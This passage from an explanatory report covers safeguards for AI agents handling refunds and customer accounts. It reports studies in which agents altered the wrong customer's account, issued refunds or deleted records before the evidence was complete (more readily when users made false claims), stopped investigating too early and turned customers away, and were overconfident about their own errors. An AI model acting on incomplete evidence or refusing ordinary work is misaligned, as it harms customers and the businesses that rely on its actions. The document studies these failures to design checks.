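These problems also affect customer accounts. Zhao and colleagues took a standard test of retail agents and added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Returning both accounts reduced the mistakes but often exposed one customer's data to the other.

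The best fix was a search that required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. When the customer was truthful and knew the address, agents could not change the wrong account, and they completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent when no second customer existed. A fraudster who knows the address would still get in, so the shop would also need a login.

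Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, test a wider range of evidence, and their main example is an agent refunding a duplicate charge. Before it refunds charge C2, it must have established that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up another charge, C1, doesn't count, even if the amounts are identical. If $\mathcal{R}(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ requires, then

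$$a \text{ is supported} \iff \text{every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

The agents judged a proposed action far better than they handled a task themselves:

| Model, with its own company's software | Judged a proposed action correctly | Completed a one-action task correctly | Acted before the evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
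| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

The last column covers only runs in which the agent tried to act. The gap resembles the one between knowing and doing. Harder cases don't explain it, because three set-ups correctly judged at least 95 per cent of the one-action cases but completed at most 52 per cent of the same cases.

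An agent also couldn't pass just by refusing to act. In cases where the agent should have investigated and then done nothing, the ten set-ups stopped too early 22 to 63 per cent of the time. At the refund desk, that would mean turning customers away without looking at their payments.

Lin and colleagues also removed a decisive record from 43 tasks. Three of the set-ups still acted in about half of the cases, but did so much less often when the requester said someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. With DeepSeek, for example, the number fell from 23 to 6. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that earlier agents wrongly deleted or closed a record in 67 per cent of runs when the user said nothing about its contents, but in only 28 per cent when the user falsely said it was empty. Such a claim seems to give these agents something to check.

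An unsupported refund can still be correct, since the charge may well have been a duplicate. The agents also weren't told which facts the examiners required. So these rates overstate how many wrong refunds a shop would issue. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten set-ups acted correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. That suggests a simple safeguard, which is to have ordinary software block the refund tool until the necessary records are in. Until then, the system would have to keep looking or refer the case.

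### Referring the doubtful cases

When records don't settle a claim, the system has to decide how sure it needs to be to act. *Abstention* means declining to act and referring the case to someone else. Commonly, the system rates its confidence and is allowed to act only above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers the error rate but leaves more cases for employees.

Suppose the refund system handles 1,000 complaints. It is 99 per cent confident about 500 of them and gets 5 wrong. It is 95 per cent confident about 250 and gets 10 wrong, 85 per cent confident about 150 and gets 30 wrong, and 60 per cent confident about 100 and gets 45 wrong. With the earlier costs, a right refund gains £5, a wrong one loses £95 and a referral costs £1:

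| The system acts if its confidence is at least | Share of complaints it handles | Errors among those | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1% | £1,500 |
| 95% | 75% | 2% | £2,000 |
| 85% | 90% | 5% | −£100 |
| 60% | 100% | 9% | −£4,000 |

In the third row, the system is right about 95 per cent of the complaints it handles, which is above the shop's standard of 94 per cent, yet the shop loses money. The system is right about only 80 per cent of the 150 extra complaints, but the easy complaints raise the average and hide this. The shop should choose the cut-off by looking at the complaints just above it.

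The confidence ratings in this example aren't *calibrated*, because the system is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 85 per cent confident. This does little harm, because the shop can count how often the system was right at each rating and use those figures instead. It is much worse if the wrong answers get the same ratings as the right ones, because then no cut-off separates them.

Models from late 2025 were too confident and only moderately good at picking out their mistakes. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave 12 models 38 kinds of task and had them rate their confidence, the effort a question took and their ability to answer it. For most models, effort or ability predicted mistakes better than confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by about 7 to 10 percentage points of AUC on average. The researchers then let some of the models decline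 hard questions:

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | When it could decline | When it considered confidence, effort and ability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.2% |

A model that detected its own errors perfectly would score 100 per cent in the last two columns. These models still gave wrong answers to about half or more of the questions they chose to answer. The questions were chosen to be hard, so the shop shouldn't expect the same figures for refunds. Newer models may also do better.

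Gemini's case is the most useful for the shop. When Gemini considered effort and ability before answering, its ratings better predicted which answers would be wrong, but it still hardly ever declined to answer. The shop should therefore collect the ratings and have ordinary software apply the cut-off, rather than rely on the system to stop itself.

Confidence also can't reveal a problem that the system has no sign of. If a search tool shows an agent one customer record and hides the other, the agent has no reason to doubt the one it sees. GAPS got every temporary hold wrong in the same way, and it might have been fully confident each time.

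### Who decides which checks are enough

With these measures, the shop may see no need to grade the system's understanding. It can give the system more permissions based on its record, block refunds until the evidence is available, and refer doubtful cases.

New cases are difficult because someone has to decide in advance what to check. Suppose the shop's software requires one order, two completed payments and no earlier refund before refunding a duplicate charge. When the shop starts selling on instalments, a customer who has paid two instalments on a sofa meets all three requirements, but the refund is wrong. The list worked before only because its author understood what a duplicate charge was under the old rules.

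Utah faces the same question about renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's in-person doctor. The number of renewals on which reviewers agreed with the system can't answer this alone, because reviewers without the record could miss the same problem as the system.

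The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes routine renewals as administrative work, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the board is right, a renewal could pass every check for interactions and warning signs and still be a mistake, because nobody asked whether the patient should now be taking something else.

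Staged permission involves a similar judgement. A rule that 250 reviewed decisions are enough for a whole class of drugs assumes that success with some of the drugs is good evidence about the rest. Someone who understands the drugs has to make that assumption, and the count can't confirm it for a drug that hasn't come up in those decisions.

If employees write the checks and revise them whenever the rules change, the shop doesn't need to grade the AI system's understanding, as long as it lets the system act only on the kinds of complaint the employees had in mind. A grade becomes useful if the shop wants the system to work out on its own what a new kind of complaint requires.

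The shop could test this by inventing 50 new policies, each requiring four checks, and counting how many of the 200 checks the system lists. If it lists 95 per cent of them and its omissions are independent, its list will be complete for only about 81 per cent of the policies. Under the rest, it could keep issuing wrong refunds even when every check on its list is satisfied.
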